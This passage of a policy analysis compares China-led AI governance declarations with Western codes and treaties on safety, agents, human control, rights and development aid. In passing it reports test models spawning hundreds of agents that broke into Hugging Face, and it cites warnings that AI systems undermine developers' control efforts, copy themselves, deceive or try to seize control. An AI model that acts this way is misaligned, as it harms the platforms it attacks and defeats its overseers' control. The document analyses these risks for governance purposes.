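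The 2026 Chair's Statement goes further than either Western text in one respect, by calling in point 10 for "crisis management and emergency response mechanisms on a global scale". To be useful, these would need at least a contact in each government who could answer at any hour, agreement on what counts as an AI emergency, and people with the authority to shut a system down. The statement covers none of this. The proposal appears in the same sentence as terrorism and organised crime, so it may not extend to accidents.

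A global mechanism also has support outside China. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter asking EU leaders to back Canada's proposed international Technology Stability Board for AI. The letter came from three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers.

### Data security and criminal misuse

All four texts call for data security, which in practice means stopping outsiders from stealing or altering data and stopping companies from collecting personal information illegally. The 2025 plan extends this to the collection of training data. This matters for safety as well as privacy, because an attacker who adds false or malicious examples to the training data can change how a model behaves.

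Western texts address the theft of the model itself more directly. A trained model consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner's safeguards. The Hiroshima code recommends physical security, cybersecurity and protection against disloyal employees. The EU code requires each developer to specify which kinds of attacker its defences should withstand. None of the Chinese texts mentions weights, although the Action Plan's "secure development standards" could include protecting them.

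China's support for open-source AI may partly explain the difference, because developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download. The EU code's security measures stop applying once the weights are public, because there is nothing left to steal.

Three of the Chinese texts use almost the same words to call for joint action against the use of AI by terrorists, extremists and international criminal groups. The 2025 plan mentions misuse only in general terms. Companies could check their customers, block requests for help with attacks and pass evidence to the police, while governments could share intelligence. The texts do not divide the work between companies and governments. They also do not define extremism, so each government would use its own definition, which in some cases includes peaceful opponents.

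The G7 code puts more responsibility on developers, who should not build or release systems in ways that "facilitate terrorism" or "promote criminal misuse".

### Frontier models and AI agents

The 2026 additions concern systems that were much less advanced when China announced the Initiative. Guardrails on a language model can include training it to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its inputs and outputs, and limiting access to approved users. The EU code gives the same examples and adds that safeguards must be robust against attempts to bypass them, while the Chair's Statement calls only for "necessary" guardrails.

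It also leaves open the difficult problem of keeping guardrails on open-source models. Point 3 encourages open-source development "in a responsible manner" and point 8 calls for guardrails, but anyone who downloads a model's weights can retrain it to stop refusing harmful requests. A developer following both points would have to decide whether some models are too dangerous to publish. The EU code at least requires developers to consider how they will release a model when they choose its safeguards.

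An incident in July 2026 shows what point 9, on AI agents, could mean in practice. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, while being tested by the company, produced more than 700 agents that jointly broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under point 9, the agents should have had clear limits on what they could do, a record of their behaviour and an alarm for dangerous actions. A working alarm might have let staff stop the agents before they did damage.

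But point 9 describes agents as "new forms of AI products and services", and these agents were not yet a product, so a company could argue that the statement did not apply to its internal tests. The EU code avoids this gap by covering a model's whole life cycle, including development before release.

Yao, the Fudan researcher who sees the Chair's Statement as a move towards more concrete governance, presents it as a middle way between two mistakes: seeing only the risks and adding restrictions until there is little room to innovate, and pursuing speed and leaving governance until something goes wrong. Yao thinks agile and tiered management avoids both because the rules can change with the technology.

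This is a reasonable account of what the Chinese drafters were aiming for. The 2026 text is more concrete than its predecessors, though less original when compared with Western texts. The G7 had already addressed the developers of the most advanced systems in 2023, and the OECD added agents to its reporting system in May 2026, two months before the Shanghai conference. The EU code also shows that flexible rules can be demanding. Developers can choose their methods and are expected to keep up with the state of the art, but the code specifies who has to act.

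### What happens when a developer fails

A developer that ignores the Chinese texts or the Hiroshima code faces no penalty, but the Hiroshima code at least has a public record of who claims to follow it. The OECD (2026) reports that more than 50 organisations promised to use the updated reporting system when it appeared in May 2026. By 19 November, the OECD's list had about 60 reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft had each submitted two, and no organisation based in China had submitted any.

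The reports are a weak check because the OECD publishes them without reviewing or verifying them. Still, a journalist can compare what OpenAI wrote about its testing with what it did. That isn't possible for a company that has only received the advice in the Chair's Statement, because there is no report to compare.

The EU has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own tests on a model, order changes and, in serious cases, restrict a model's sale in the EU, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The office sent its first formal questions in late August, including some about outside testing and how models are monitored after release.

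The first months have also shown the limits of this system. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told ECO and other media in November that companies had been reporting incidents, but that Brussels still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. The two-day deadline also does little for incidents that developers have not noticed, and Virkkunen said companies did not always know what their agents were doing.

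According to the open letter that Uuk describes, the most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about their own models, such as how much computing power they used and how the models performed in tests. The letter calls on the EU to build the capacity to check those claims.

These powers already apply to Chinese companies. Virkkunen said in October that several had received binding requests for information, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026), which did not name the companies. The requests may have been about copyright rather than safety, since the AI Office had also asked more than 30 companies about their training data.

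## What do they mean by keeping AI controllable?

"Controllable" can mean that operators are able to predict and stop an AI system, that humanity keeps control of very capable AI, or that the state keeps control of technology, suppliers and information. The declarations mostly support the first meaning. The other two are easier to find in documents that Chinese officials and Party writers wrote largely for domestic readers, especially a technical framework on AI safety and an essay in the Communist Party's theory journal.

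### "Always under human control", from 2023 to 2026

The 2026 Chair's Statement calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. The 2023 Initiative had already included this idea, although the 2025 Action Plan left it out. The file that China sent to UNCTAD shows it in both the Chinese and English texts of the Initiative. The Chinese is 确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下.

| Text | Wording on control | Who should act |
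|---|---|---|
| 2023 Initiative | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | "R&D entities" |
| 2024 Shanghai Declaration | "on the basis of human decision-making and supervision" | "We", when using AI to prevent AI risks |
| 2025 Action Plan | "ensuring safety and controllability" | "All parties" |
| 2026 Chair's Statement | "ensure that AI always remains under human control" | "We" |

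The Shanghai Declaration's phrase is much narrower than the Initiative's. It applies only when people use AI as a safety tool, for example to scan other models for flaws. The Chinese is slightly firmer than the English, which translates jianguan (监管) as "supervision" here but as "regulation" in the declaration's previous sentence.

China's capacity-building plan of September 2024 uses "controllability" in a heading, but the text below it is about fairness, risk assessment and the interests of developing countries. The word seems to be little more than a general label for well-behaved AI there. The 2025 Action Plan pairs it with safety and doesn't explain it either. That plan also omits human control, but this probably doesn't reflect a change in China's position, since a Chinese government-backed framework used the full phrase seven weeks later.

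The phrase appeared in a different context in 2026. In 2023 it was part of a sentence about developers, who should also make AI easier to explain and improve the accuracy of their data, so human control looked like a quality that engineers build into a product. In the version of the Chair's Statement that Jiemian published, it comes at the end of a list of public measures such as laws, monitoring and emergency response. Xi (2026) gave nearly the same list in the same order in *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, the speech that opened the conference, so the two texts probably had the same drafters. Xi also told the audience to keep refining measures "to forestall loss of control", a line that is not in the Chair's Statement.

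### Predicting and stopping a system

The *AI Safety Governance Framework* (2024) is the best guide to what the Initiative means in practice. TC260, China's national standards committee for cybersecurity, wrote it expressly to implement the Initiative, but it has no legal force.

Much of it treats control as good operating practice. Organisations that use AI in government, critical infrastructure or health should ensure it works "under human authorization", record when staff reject its decisions, and be able to switch quickly to human-run methods after an accident. Developers should be able to restore an earlier version of a commercial product. If a hospital's diagnostic system began making mistakes after an update, for instance, the hospital could go back to the previous version or rely on its doctors alone.

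Version 2.0, from September 2025, goes further. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) highlights its call for "circuit breakers and one-click control" in extreme situations and its principle that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages. In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and users should have the last word on an agent's decisions. Two months later, the Chair's Statement called for limits on agents.

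A final say and a stop button solve different problems. An agent can act much faster than a person can review its actions, so a user with the final say may in practice approve whatever the agent proposes. A stop button works however fast the agent acts, but only if someone notices the problem in time and the agent cannot bypass the button.

The declarations are much less practical than the framework. None of the four calls for a way to shut a system down. When the Chair's Statement applies "controllable" to data, the word presumably means that someone decides who may use the data and where it may go, since it can hardly refer to a machine's behaviour.

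### Humanity's control of very capable AI

The Chinese phrase for "human control" uses renlei (人类), which means humankind. This fits the idea that humanity as a whole must stay in charge, but renlei is also the ordinary word for humans as opposed to machines, so the word alone doesn't show that this is the intended meaning. None of the four declarations describes an AI system escaping control.

TC260's 2024 framework lists the risk that future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try "to seize control from humans". This is close to what Western researchers mean by loss of control. But TC260 put it last in its list of risks, under "ethical risks", next to discrimination and changes to the traditional social order. The framework's table of technical remedies gives only one for this risk, which is emergency controls for AI in key sectors such as government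 and infrastructure. Those controls would do little about a system that had already copied itself onto computers elsewhere.

Version 2.0 gives the danger more weight. It adds the possibility of a sudden leap in AI's intelligence and a principle of preventing loss of control that could threaten humanity's survival, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025). Under this version, developers are also expected to test regularly whether a model could get out of control. Hong Yanqing, a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology quoted by Sheehan and Singer, considered the treatment of extreme risks one of the most important updates. A further update in September 2026 noted that AI was increasingly capable of deception, according to Mint's *China also thinks AI could kill us* (2026).

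Even version 2.0, though, uses "loss of control" (shikong, 失控) in more than one sense. The term also covers terrorists learning from a model how to make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. In that case the AI is doing what its user asked, and the authorities have lost control of dangerous knowledge.

The legal scholar Li Qiang, who wrote the Tsinghua glossary, found no established Chinese definition of the term as applied to AI. Li proposes that control is lost when a system doesn't work towards the goals people intended, or when people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene. The first condition is very broad, since it could cover a navigation app that sends drivers the wrong way.

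Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law that courts have used to decide whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it funds or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" requires proof that the state ordered the particular acts. The choice of test would matter greatly for AI agents, because a company that sets an agent's general task might pass the first test but fail the second for most of what the agent does. The declarations call for human control without specifying which standard would be enough.

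The starkest warning appeared in November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal. In *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*, an essay published under the name Qing Yuan, the author writes that frontier models already show signs of slipping free of human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan adds that traditional methods of evaluation struggle to predict what advanced agents can do. The journal's website repeated the warning eleven days later in a shorter piece, *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?*

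In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) reports that the Carnegie analyst Matt Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that some Chinese readers take zhineng baofa (智能爆发), the term for "intelligence explosion", to mean a looser "burst" of intelligence.

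The warning is also less dramatic in context. It ends a paragraph about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan proposes familiar remedies, including risk warning, emergency response and AI that "always" stays under human control, and the essay doesn't propose slowing development. Still, editors at a Party journal are unlikely to have published a sentence about human survival by accident.

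Chinese scientists have been more specific in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers from China and the West. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed "red lines", including that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help. The statement from their Shanghai meeting in July 2025, which Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao signed, was mainly about human control. The signatories warned that some AI systems already showed the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' efforts to control them. They wanted governments to require safety assurances from developers and to agree on verifiable red lines.

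These are the scientists' own texts and do not commit the Chinese government to anything. The Action Plan released in Shanghai the same month contains no red lines. But Chinese officials consult academics on AI policy, so the dialogues are one plausible way these worries reached documents like version 2.0.

### The state's control of technology and information

The 2024 framework treats dependence on foreign technology as an AI safety risk. A model that behaves as its makers intend can still be beyond China's control if a foreign company can switch off the service or a foreign government can block the supply of chips. The framework refers to countries that use export restrictions to "maliciously disrupt the global AI supply chain", and proposes developing chips and software jointly in response. It also lists threats to "ideological security" from AI-generated content and includes a principle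 of safeguarding "national sovereignty, security and development interests".

In a September 2026 article, China's security minister, Chen Yixin, put the security of the regime at the top of his list of six main risks, according to Vesti's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект*, a Bulgarian report based on Newsweek. He was concerned that hostile forces could use AI models outside Chinese control to spread messages that endanger "political security".

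The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) gave a rather different impression, describing the article as a warning that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control. An American official told the newspaper that the article reflected private thinking in Xi's government. "Runaway" suggests a system that nobody controls, but most of the risks in the Bulgarian account come from people: foreign spies, hostile propagandists and governments that restrict exports. The Straits Times likewise reported Chen's fear that advanced American models could endanger China's critical infrastructure. The article is therefore better evidence of concern about foreign AI than of concern about AI escaping human control.

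The declarations support this third meaning less than the domestic documents do. They defend state interests in separate passages on interference in other countries' affairs, obedience to local law and, in the Initiative, the supply chain. If "human control" simply meant state control, the Initiative would have little need for the term, and assigning the task to developers would be odd.

### Does Beijing take loss of control seriously?

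One reading is that Chinese leaders have come to regard loss of control as a real danger. The warnings have become more explicit each year since 2024, and they first came from a technical committee but now come from the president. Xi warned of a "loss of control" in June 2026, a month before the Shanghai speech, according to CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development*.

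The framework's intended audience also matters, because a text written for diplomats could be mostly for show. Sheehan and Singer conclude that version 2.0 was mainly for domestic use. The regulator released it at a Chinese cybersecurity event, although the UN General Assembly was meeting the following week, and ten days after the release TC260 invited organisations to help write a standard on grading AI risks. The agent guidelines of May 2026 are further evidence, since they turn part of the concern into instructions for companies.

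The opposite reading is that the language of control mainly serves the state, and China's binding AI rules are the best evidence for it. Sheehan and Singer find that the main purpose of those rules has been to control politically sensitive content, and they don't expect this to change. The first version of the framework led to a list of planned standards, and those that Sheehan and Singer report as in force by October 2025 covered the labelling of AI-generated content. Such labels help people recognise fakes and help a government police information, but they don't stop an AI system from copying itself.

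China's refusal to slow down doesn't prove that its concern about losing control of AI is insincere. In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI called for slower development of frontier AI. A China Daily editorial dismissed this as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, and Global Times called Anthropic's proposal a "Cold War playbook". Anthropic's chief executive had also argued for keeping democracies' lead over autocracies as large as possible, so even a Chinese government that sincerely feared losing control of AI would have had good reason to reject those terms. The refusal still suggests that Beijing fears falling behind more than it fears an imminent loss of control. Some engineers at leading Chinese labs told Mint that an existential threat seemed distant because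 their models still trailed American ones.

The two readings are compatible, because the fear Sheehan and Singer describe is that AI could escape "human—and therefore the party's—control". Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Lab, openly combined the two aims in a commentary on the regulator's website. Wang said version 2.0 was meant to protect national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity (China Daily, 2025).

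On this evidence, Chinese officials probably take loss of control seriously, but as one danger among many and with less urgency than political content or competition with the United States. Their commitment would be tested if the interests of the state and of humanity conflicted, for example if a model at a Chinese laboratory evaded its controls. A government concerned mainly with its own position might keep the incident secret instead of quickly warning other countries. The *Qiushi* essay is not very encouraging on this point. Qing Yuan regrets that distrust between major powers has held up joint risk assessment, but recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief.

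The declarations also leave open which humans should have control. Under the phrase used in the Initiative and the Chair's Statement, a powerful AI system that completely obeyed a security service would count as being under human control. The narrower understanding between China and the United States at least specifies a decision that humans should control, the use of nuclear weapons.

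## What do they say about ethics and human rights?

The four declarations call for AI that serves people, treats them fairly and protects their personal data, but none of them contains the phrase "human rights". China has accepted that phrase in other texts on AI, most clearly in a UNESCO recommendation that also opposes mass surveillance. Western texts make human rights central, although the one treaty among them is not yet in force and largely exempts national security work.

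### The 2022 ethics paper

The earliest document listed in *Artificial Intelligence Issues*, from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is a November 2022 paper on ethics. *Paper calls for ethical governance of artificial intelligence* (Wang, 2022) reports that China submitted the ethics paper in Geneva to a meeting of the states that belong to a treaty on conventional weapons. A science ministry committee had issued ethical norms for AI inside China a year earlier. The norms, translated in CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released*, set six basic requirements, including human welfare, fairness, privacy and controllability, and 18 more specific ones, but no penalties.

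The Chinese government's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Strengthening Ethical Governance* (2022) offered similar ideas as advice to all governments, and the 2023 Initiative reused much of it. Both texts put ethics first and call for ethical review of science and technology, clear "responsibilities and power boundaries" for the organisations involved in AI, and a timely response to ethical concerns at home and abroad.

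The Initiative omits some of the 2022 paper's proposals that were most useful to individuals. These called on governments to prepare compensation measures, improve the way people withdraw permission to use their data, and guarantee "the public's rights of knowledge and meaningful participation". The Shanghai Declaration later called for public consultation and surveys so that the public could take part in decisions on AI, but did not describe taking part as a right.

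The 2022 paper also warned that misuse of AI may "violate human rights and fundamental freedoms", according to the highlights in China Justice Observer's *China Submits Position Paper on Regulating AI's Military Applications*. The Initiative left this warning out eleven months later. The audience may partly explain the omission. The paper went to a treaty meeting in Geneva, where such language is routine, while Xi announced the Initiative at China's own summit.

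### What the ethical clauses cover

Three of the four declarations call for a "people-centred" approach, while the 2025 Action Plan uses the phrase "in service of humanity". The English version of the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs bases this approach on "ensuring social security" and respecting humanity's "rights and interests". "Social security" here translates shehui anquan (社会安全), which means the safety or security of society, not pensions, as an English reader might assume. A government could therefore use the clause to defend public order as well as the people AI affects.

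The phrase "AI for good" appears in all four declarations. The Initiative gives the fullest explanation: AI that respects international law and humanity's common values of "peace, development, equity, justice, democracy, and freedom". That list is a standard formula in Xi's diplomacy. The Initiative doesn't define democracy or freedom, and none of the three later declarations mentions either.

The Initiative is again the most specific on fairness. It opposes bias based on ethnicity, belief, nationality or gender at every stage, from collecting data to using the finished product. The Shanghai Declaration opposes "discriminatory and exclusive data training", and the Action Plan calls for eliminating bias from data and algorithms. The 2026 Chair's Statement lists fairness among its principles but applies it to the distribution of power and to competition between companies. It has no clause on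 discrimination against people, such as by a recruitment program that ranks women's applications lower than men's.

All four texts protect personal information. The first two oppose its "illegal collection and use", so the protection depends largely on national law. If a country's law lets the police record everyone's movements with street cameras, the clause does not restrict it.

The Action Plan calls for attention to the "digital and intelligent rights and interests of women and children" in a sentence about teaching the public to use AI. It doesn't list those rights, so the clause could mean protection from sexual deepfakes or simply equal access to computer classes. The Chair's Statement calls for safeguarding workers' "rights and dignity" as AI changes employment. That wording could support limits on software that gives delivery riders impossible deadlines. It probably doesn't cover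 the riders' freedom to form their own union, because Chinese law allows only unions within one official federation.

The clauses on culture also cover social systems. In 2024 the conference asked countries to respect each other's economic and social systems, as well as their religious and cultural traditions, when they cooperate on AI. Point 15 of the 2026 statement again calls for respect for different cultures and social systems, and also asks for AI to be adapted to different cultures. Adapting AI addresses a real problem, because a model trained mostly on English text may serve speakers of Khmer or Swahili badly. But "social systems" includes political systems, and respecting those is a separate issue from making AI work well in more languages.

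### Rights and interests

A human right belongs to an individual, who can assert it against the state. Suppose a government uses AI to detect benefit fraud, and it wrongly stops a woman's payments. If she has an enforceable right, she can demand reasons, complain to an independent body or go to court. A judge can order the government to pay her even if ministers believe the system saves far more than its mistakes cost.

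If the state has only promised to protect her interests, officials may still correct the mistake, perhaps quickly. But they can choose not to, and they may weigh her loss against the benefit to everyone else.

The Initiative's Chinese term, quanyi (权益), combines the words for rights and interests. "Human rights" would be renquan (人权). Quanyi can have legal force, because Chinese laws on consumers and on women use the term and people can sue under those laws. China's 2021 law on personal information also lets people refuse certain important decisions that a computer has made alone. China's constitution uses renquan, and has promised since 2004 that the state respects and protects human rights.

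The declarations are weaker on who holds the rights. The Initiative refers to the rights and interests of "humanity", and humanity as a whole cannot bring a complaint.

| Text | Whose rights, or "rights and interests", it mentions |
|---|---|
| 2022 position paper | All groups; the public |
| 2023 Initiative | Humanity; various groups; countries |
| 2024 Shanghai Declaration | Countries |
| 2025 Action Plan | Women and children; owners of patents and copyrights |
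| 2026 Chair's Statement | Workers; owners of data; countries |

The Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office's version of the 2024 declaration uses "right" or "rights" only for countries, which it says should have equal rights to develop and use AI and a right to independent development. Nothing in it addresses the position of the woman who lost her benefits, beyond a general call for accountability in the use of AI. *WAICO emerges* (2026), a legal commentary from the Hungarian university publisher Ludovika, found that none of the statements on the new organisation discussed human rights.

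The Action Plan supports human rights indirectly. Point 11 calls on countries to fulfil their commitments under the UN's Global Digital Compact, which include protecting human rights online. A diplomat could start from this point to argue that China accepts such duties for AI.

### The OECD and UNESCO texts

The OECD AI Principles ask everyone who develops or operates AI to respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values. They name privacy, equality, personal autonomy and internationally recognised labour rights, which normally include the freedom to form a union. They also ask for enough information to let people challenge an AI system's output if it harms them. China does not belong to the OECD, but in 2019 it joined the rest of the G20 in supporting principles that repeat the OECD's language on human rights.

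UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* is the most useful comparison because China and the other member states adopted it on 23 November 2021. Its first value is respect for human rights and human dignity. It asks governments to investigate harm from AI and provide redress, and states that AI systems "should not be used for social scoring or mass surveillance purposes". None of the four China-led declarations mentions surveillance or social scoring. The United States was not a UNESCO member in 2021, so on paper China had accepted a broader rule against AI surveillance than Washington had.

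The recommendation is non-binding, but China accepted it, so critics can cite it as a standard that is harder for Beijing to dismiss than a European one.

Zeng Yi, a Chinese scientist who served in UNESCO's expert group on the recommendation, presented the 2022 paper as consistent with UNESCO's text and with the international consensus on human rights, and asked for respect for cultural differences (Zeng, 2022, *China responsible on AI ethical governance*). This is a fair description of the 2022 paper but less convincing for the later declarations, which kept the respect for cultural differences, dropped the phrase "human rights" and do not cite UNESCO's recommendation. The China-led texts also lack the limit in UNESCO's 2001 declaration on cultural diversity, under which no one may use diversity to justify infringing human rights.

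### The Council of Europe convention

The Framework Convention on AI goes further than the OECD and UNESCO texts because it is a treaty. It comes from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. States that ratify it must ensure that the use of AI is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess risks, consider whether some uses need a ban or a pause, and appoint independent bodies to oversee compliance.

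The treaty's duties are flexible. A state must "adopt or maintain" suitable measures, so it can rely on laws it already has. The explanatory report from the Council of Europe (2024) states that these measures may include guidance with no legal force. It also states that the treaty creates no new human rights, since its purpose is to apply existing rights to AI.

The treaty's chapter on remedies would matter most to the woman with the stopped payments. According to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), the treaty gives people the right to request information and complain to a competent authority, and they should know when they are dealing with an AI system. But states must provide remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require, and she couldn't take her case to an international court under this treaty. Member governments would review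 how the treaty is working at a regular conference, which cannot impose penalties.

Negotiators made the treaty much looser for private companies than for public authorities. States must address the risks from companies, but they can either apply the treaty's main obligations to companies or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has promised to apply the obligations, and the EU will do so through the AI Act. Ukraine chose other measures without specifying them. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, describes the treaty as combining binding commitments with trade-offs made to reach consensus.

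The treaty has a wider exemption for national security. A state need not apply it to AI activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international law, including human rights law. The treaty does not cover national defence. It also excludes research on systems that are not yet in use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

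Sources conflict on whether the Council of Europe's AI convention is in force. On 23 October 2026, the register in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which the Council of Europe (2026) dates to 15 May 2026. Britain and Norway had only signed, and France had not signed separately from the EU. A later update in Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, wrongly reports that all three countries had ratified the convention and that it would take effect on 1 November 2025.

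The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, which do not include the EU. It cannot take effect until three months after that requirement is met. Even if four more ratifications had arrived the day after the register's October date, the convention could not have been in force by early December 2026.

Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), a Hungarian article whose title means "easy to sign, harder to keep", reports that the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls this situation "expressive hard law". The convention has the form of binding law but so far works mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting human rights without having to change much at home. Their one duty on signing, under the general law of treaties, is to avoid acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

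This weakens the contrast with the Chinese declarations, which also improve their host's reputation while requiring little of it. The contrast remains, though, because the convention's text already sets out what a person could demand from a state that ratifies it.

### Censorship, surveillance and Western exemptions

Critics argue that China's ethical language gives cover to practices that human rights law would forbid. *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives*, a paper from MERICS, a German research institute on China, describes an approach that puts state control and political security above individual rights. MERICS accepts that some of China's concern for ethics is genuine, but finds that it coexists with mass surveillance and ethnic profiling. It advises European governments to work with Chinese partners but to treat official statements on AI ethics with great caution.

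The declarations could help a censor. Suppose a foreign company offers a chatbot in a country where criticising the president is a crime. The Initiative requires suppliers to "strictly abide" by local law, so the company should block the criticism. If officials label a true report about corruption as disinformation, the clause against disinformation supports blocking that too. The company could cite no clause on free expression in its defence. The OECD's 2024 revision also calls for action against disinformation, but pairs this with respect for freedom of expression.

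The Shanghai Declaration partially safeguards free expression by making action against disinformation subject to "international and domestic legal frameworks". The protection this gives depends on the country. In 1998, China signed the main UN treaty on civil and political rights, which protects free expression, but it has not ratified it.

The preamble to the Council of Europe convention opposes using AI for repression, including through "arbitrary or unlawful surveillance and censorship practices". No China-led declaration contains an equivalent statement.

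A defender of the Chinese texts can reply that Western governments present their own tradition as universal. Beijing Review (2023) called for a global framework that includes different cultural, ethical and legal perspectives, and treated stronger AI ethics as a way to promote human rights. The history of the convention gives some support to the complaint about Western governments. The Council of Europe opened the negotiations to outside states "sharing the values and aims" of the organisation. Eleven joined, none from Africa and only Japan and Israel from Asia. China did not take part, so it could accede only by invitation, once the treaty is in force.

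The reply is much weaker as an argument against human rights themselves. A Chinese diplomat, P. C. Chang, helped draft the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948, and China accepted UNESCO's human rights language on AI only two years before the Initiative. A text can also respect different cultures and still let people complain when an AI system harms them.

The defender has a stronger argument about security agencies, which have some of the most powerful surveillance tools in any country. Both the convention and the EU AI Act exempt national security work, so a European government can support the convention's words against unlawful surveillance without applying the convention's rules on risk assessment and oversight to its own security agencies. The Chinese declarations contain no such exemption, but they also create no duties that a security agency would need to be exempt from.

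European agencies are still bound by law despite the exemption. In 2021 the European Court of Human Rights ruled, under an older treaty, that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the rights to privacy and free expression. Campaigners and journalists had brought the case themselves. The court has no jurisdiction over the United States or China.

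## What do they promise developing countries?

The China-led texts offer developing countries help with data centres, open-source models, shared data, joint laboratories and training. Few of these offers include a number or a deadline, and the two action plans that list most of them contain no budget. China has since held workshops, opened cooperation centres and supplied a weather-warning system, all on a modest scale. Free models from Chinese companies may have helped more so far, although they don't depend on the declarations.

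### Why development fills so much of the texts

At least eight of the 13 headings in the 2025 Action Plan are mainly about building, using or sharing AI, while one is about safety. Many governments want this emphasis, since a health ministry without computing power has more use for a data centre than for advice on frontier models. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, told the 2026 Shanghai conference that private investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into AI while many developing countries received "just a trickle" (Global Issues, *Global AI Governance Cannot Wait As the Digital Divide Widens*, 2026).

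The emphasis on development also suits China's diplomacy. Developing countries hold most of the seats in the UN General Assembly, and China counts itself among them. Basu (2026) argues in *China's Pivot on Global AI* that Beijing is confident partly because it believes this emphasis will appeal to these countries. In September 2025 China also issued the *AI+ International Cooperation Initiative* (2025), which links AI to the UN's development goals for 2030.

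Western-led bodies had also left China an opening. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, tried to measure it. The team, most of whom work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, compared 15 AI governance texts and bodies, including WAICO. They used public documents to score each one from 0 to 2 for its emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries.

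None of the eight Western or like-minded cases scored 2. The Seoul summit declaration and the Global Partnership on AI, a group founded mostly by advanced economies, scored 1, and the other six scored 0. Six of the seven remaining cases scored 2, including WAICO, China's 2023 Initiative, UNESCO's recommendation and the African Union's AI strategy.

The team also gave each case a score for its general orientation:

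> orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety)

Each term is 0, 0.5 or 1, so the score can range from −2 to +3. WAICO scored +2 and the EU AI Act −2. The formula treats development and rights as opposites, which is questionable because a text that strongly supported both would get the same score as one that mentioned neither.

The scores are the researchers' own judgements, and they have not yet tested whether other people would score the texts the same way. They scored WAICO from China's announcements, before any country had signed the treaty. The results also depend on which texts they chose. The EU AI Act predictably scores 0 for global development because it regulates the EU's own market. The Bletchley Declaration's 0 seems harsh, since it mentions helping developing countries build AI capacity. The sample omits the American resolution that the General Assembly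 adopted in March 2024, which has a long passage on assistance. The finding is therefore sound for the main Western clubs and laws, but it doesn't cover everything Western governments have proposed.

### What the 2025 Action Plan offers

Point 4 of the Action Plan calls for faster construction of clean power, networks, data centres and computing power, and for support for the Global South in "truly accessing" AI. It also proposes a "unified computing power standard system". Common standards could let a government combine equipment from several makers, but they could also favour the company whose designs they followed.

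Point 5 proposes cross-border open-source communities. Developing countries could retrain a free, open model in a local language and run it on their own machines, which would keep their data in the country. The plan's broader promise to share covers only "non-sensitive technology resources". It doesn't define "non-sensitive", so each government can decide what to hold back.

Under point 6, countries would jointly build datasets and "explore" a global platform for sharing data. Better data would help speakers of languages that have little text online. But a poor country could supply the data and then have to pay for the finished product. Yao's team at Fudan University warns that developing countries could long remain data providers and consumers, with little part in building models or setting standards.

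Most of the direct help is in point 12, which encourages "leading countries in AI" to set up joint laboratories, run training and build datasets with developing countries. This wording covers both the United States and China but does not commit either country to providing that help.

The proposal for mutual recognition of safety assessments also appears under point 12, with aid, rather than under the safety heading. A regulator in a country with no testing laboratory could accept a foreign test of a medical chatbot instead of paying for a new one. But it would also be relying on the foreign laboratory's idea of what is safe, which in China includes political content. The same list of aid includes "supply-demand matchmaking events for the AI industry", where companies can meet customers.

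### Two resolutions at the United Nations

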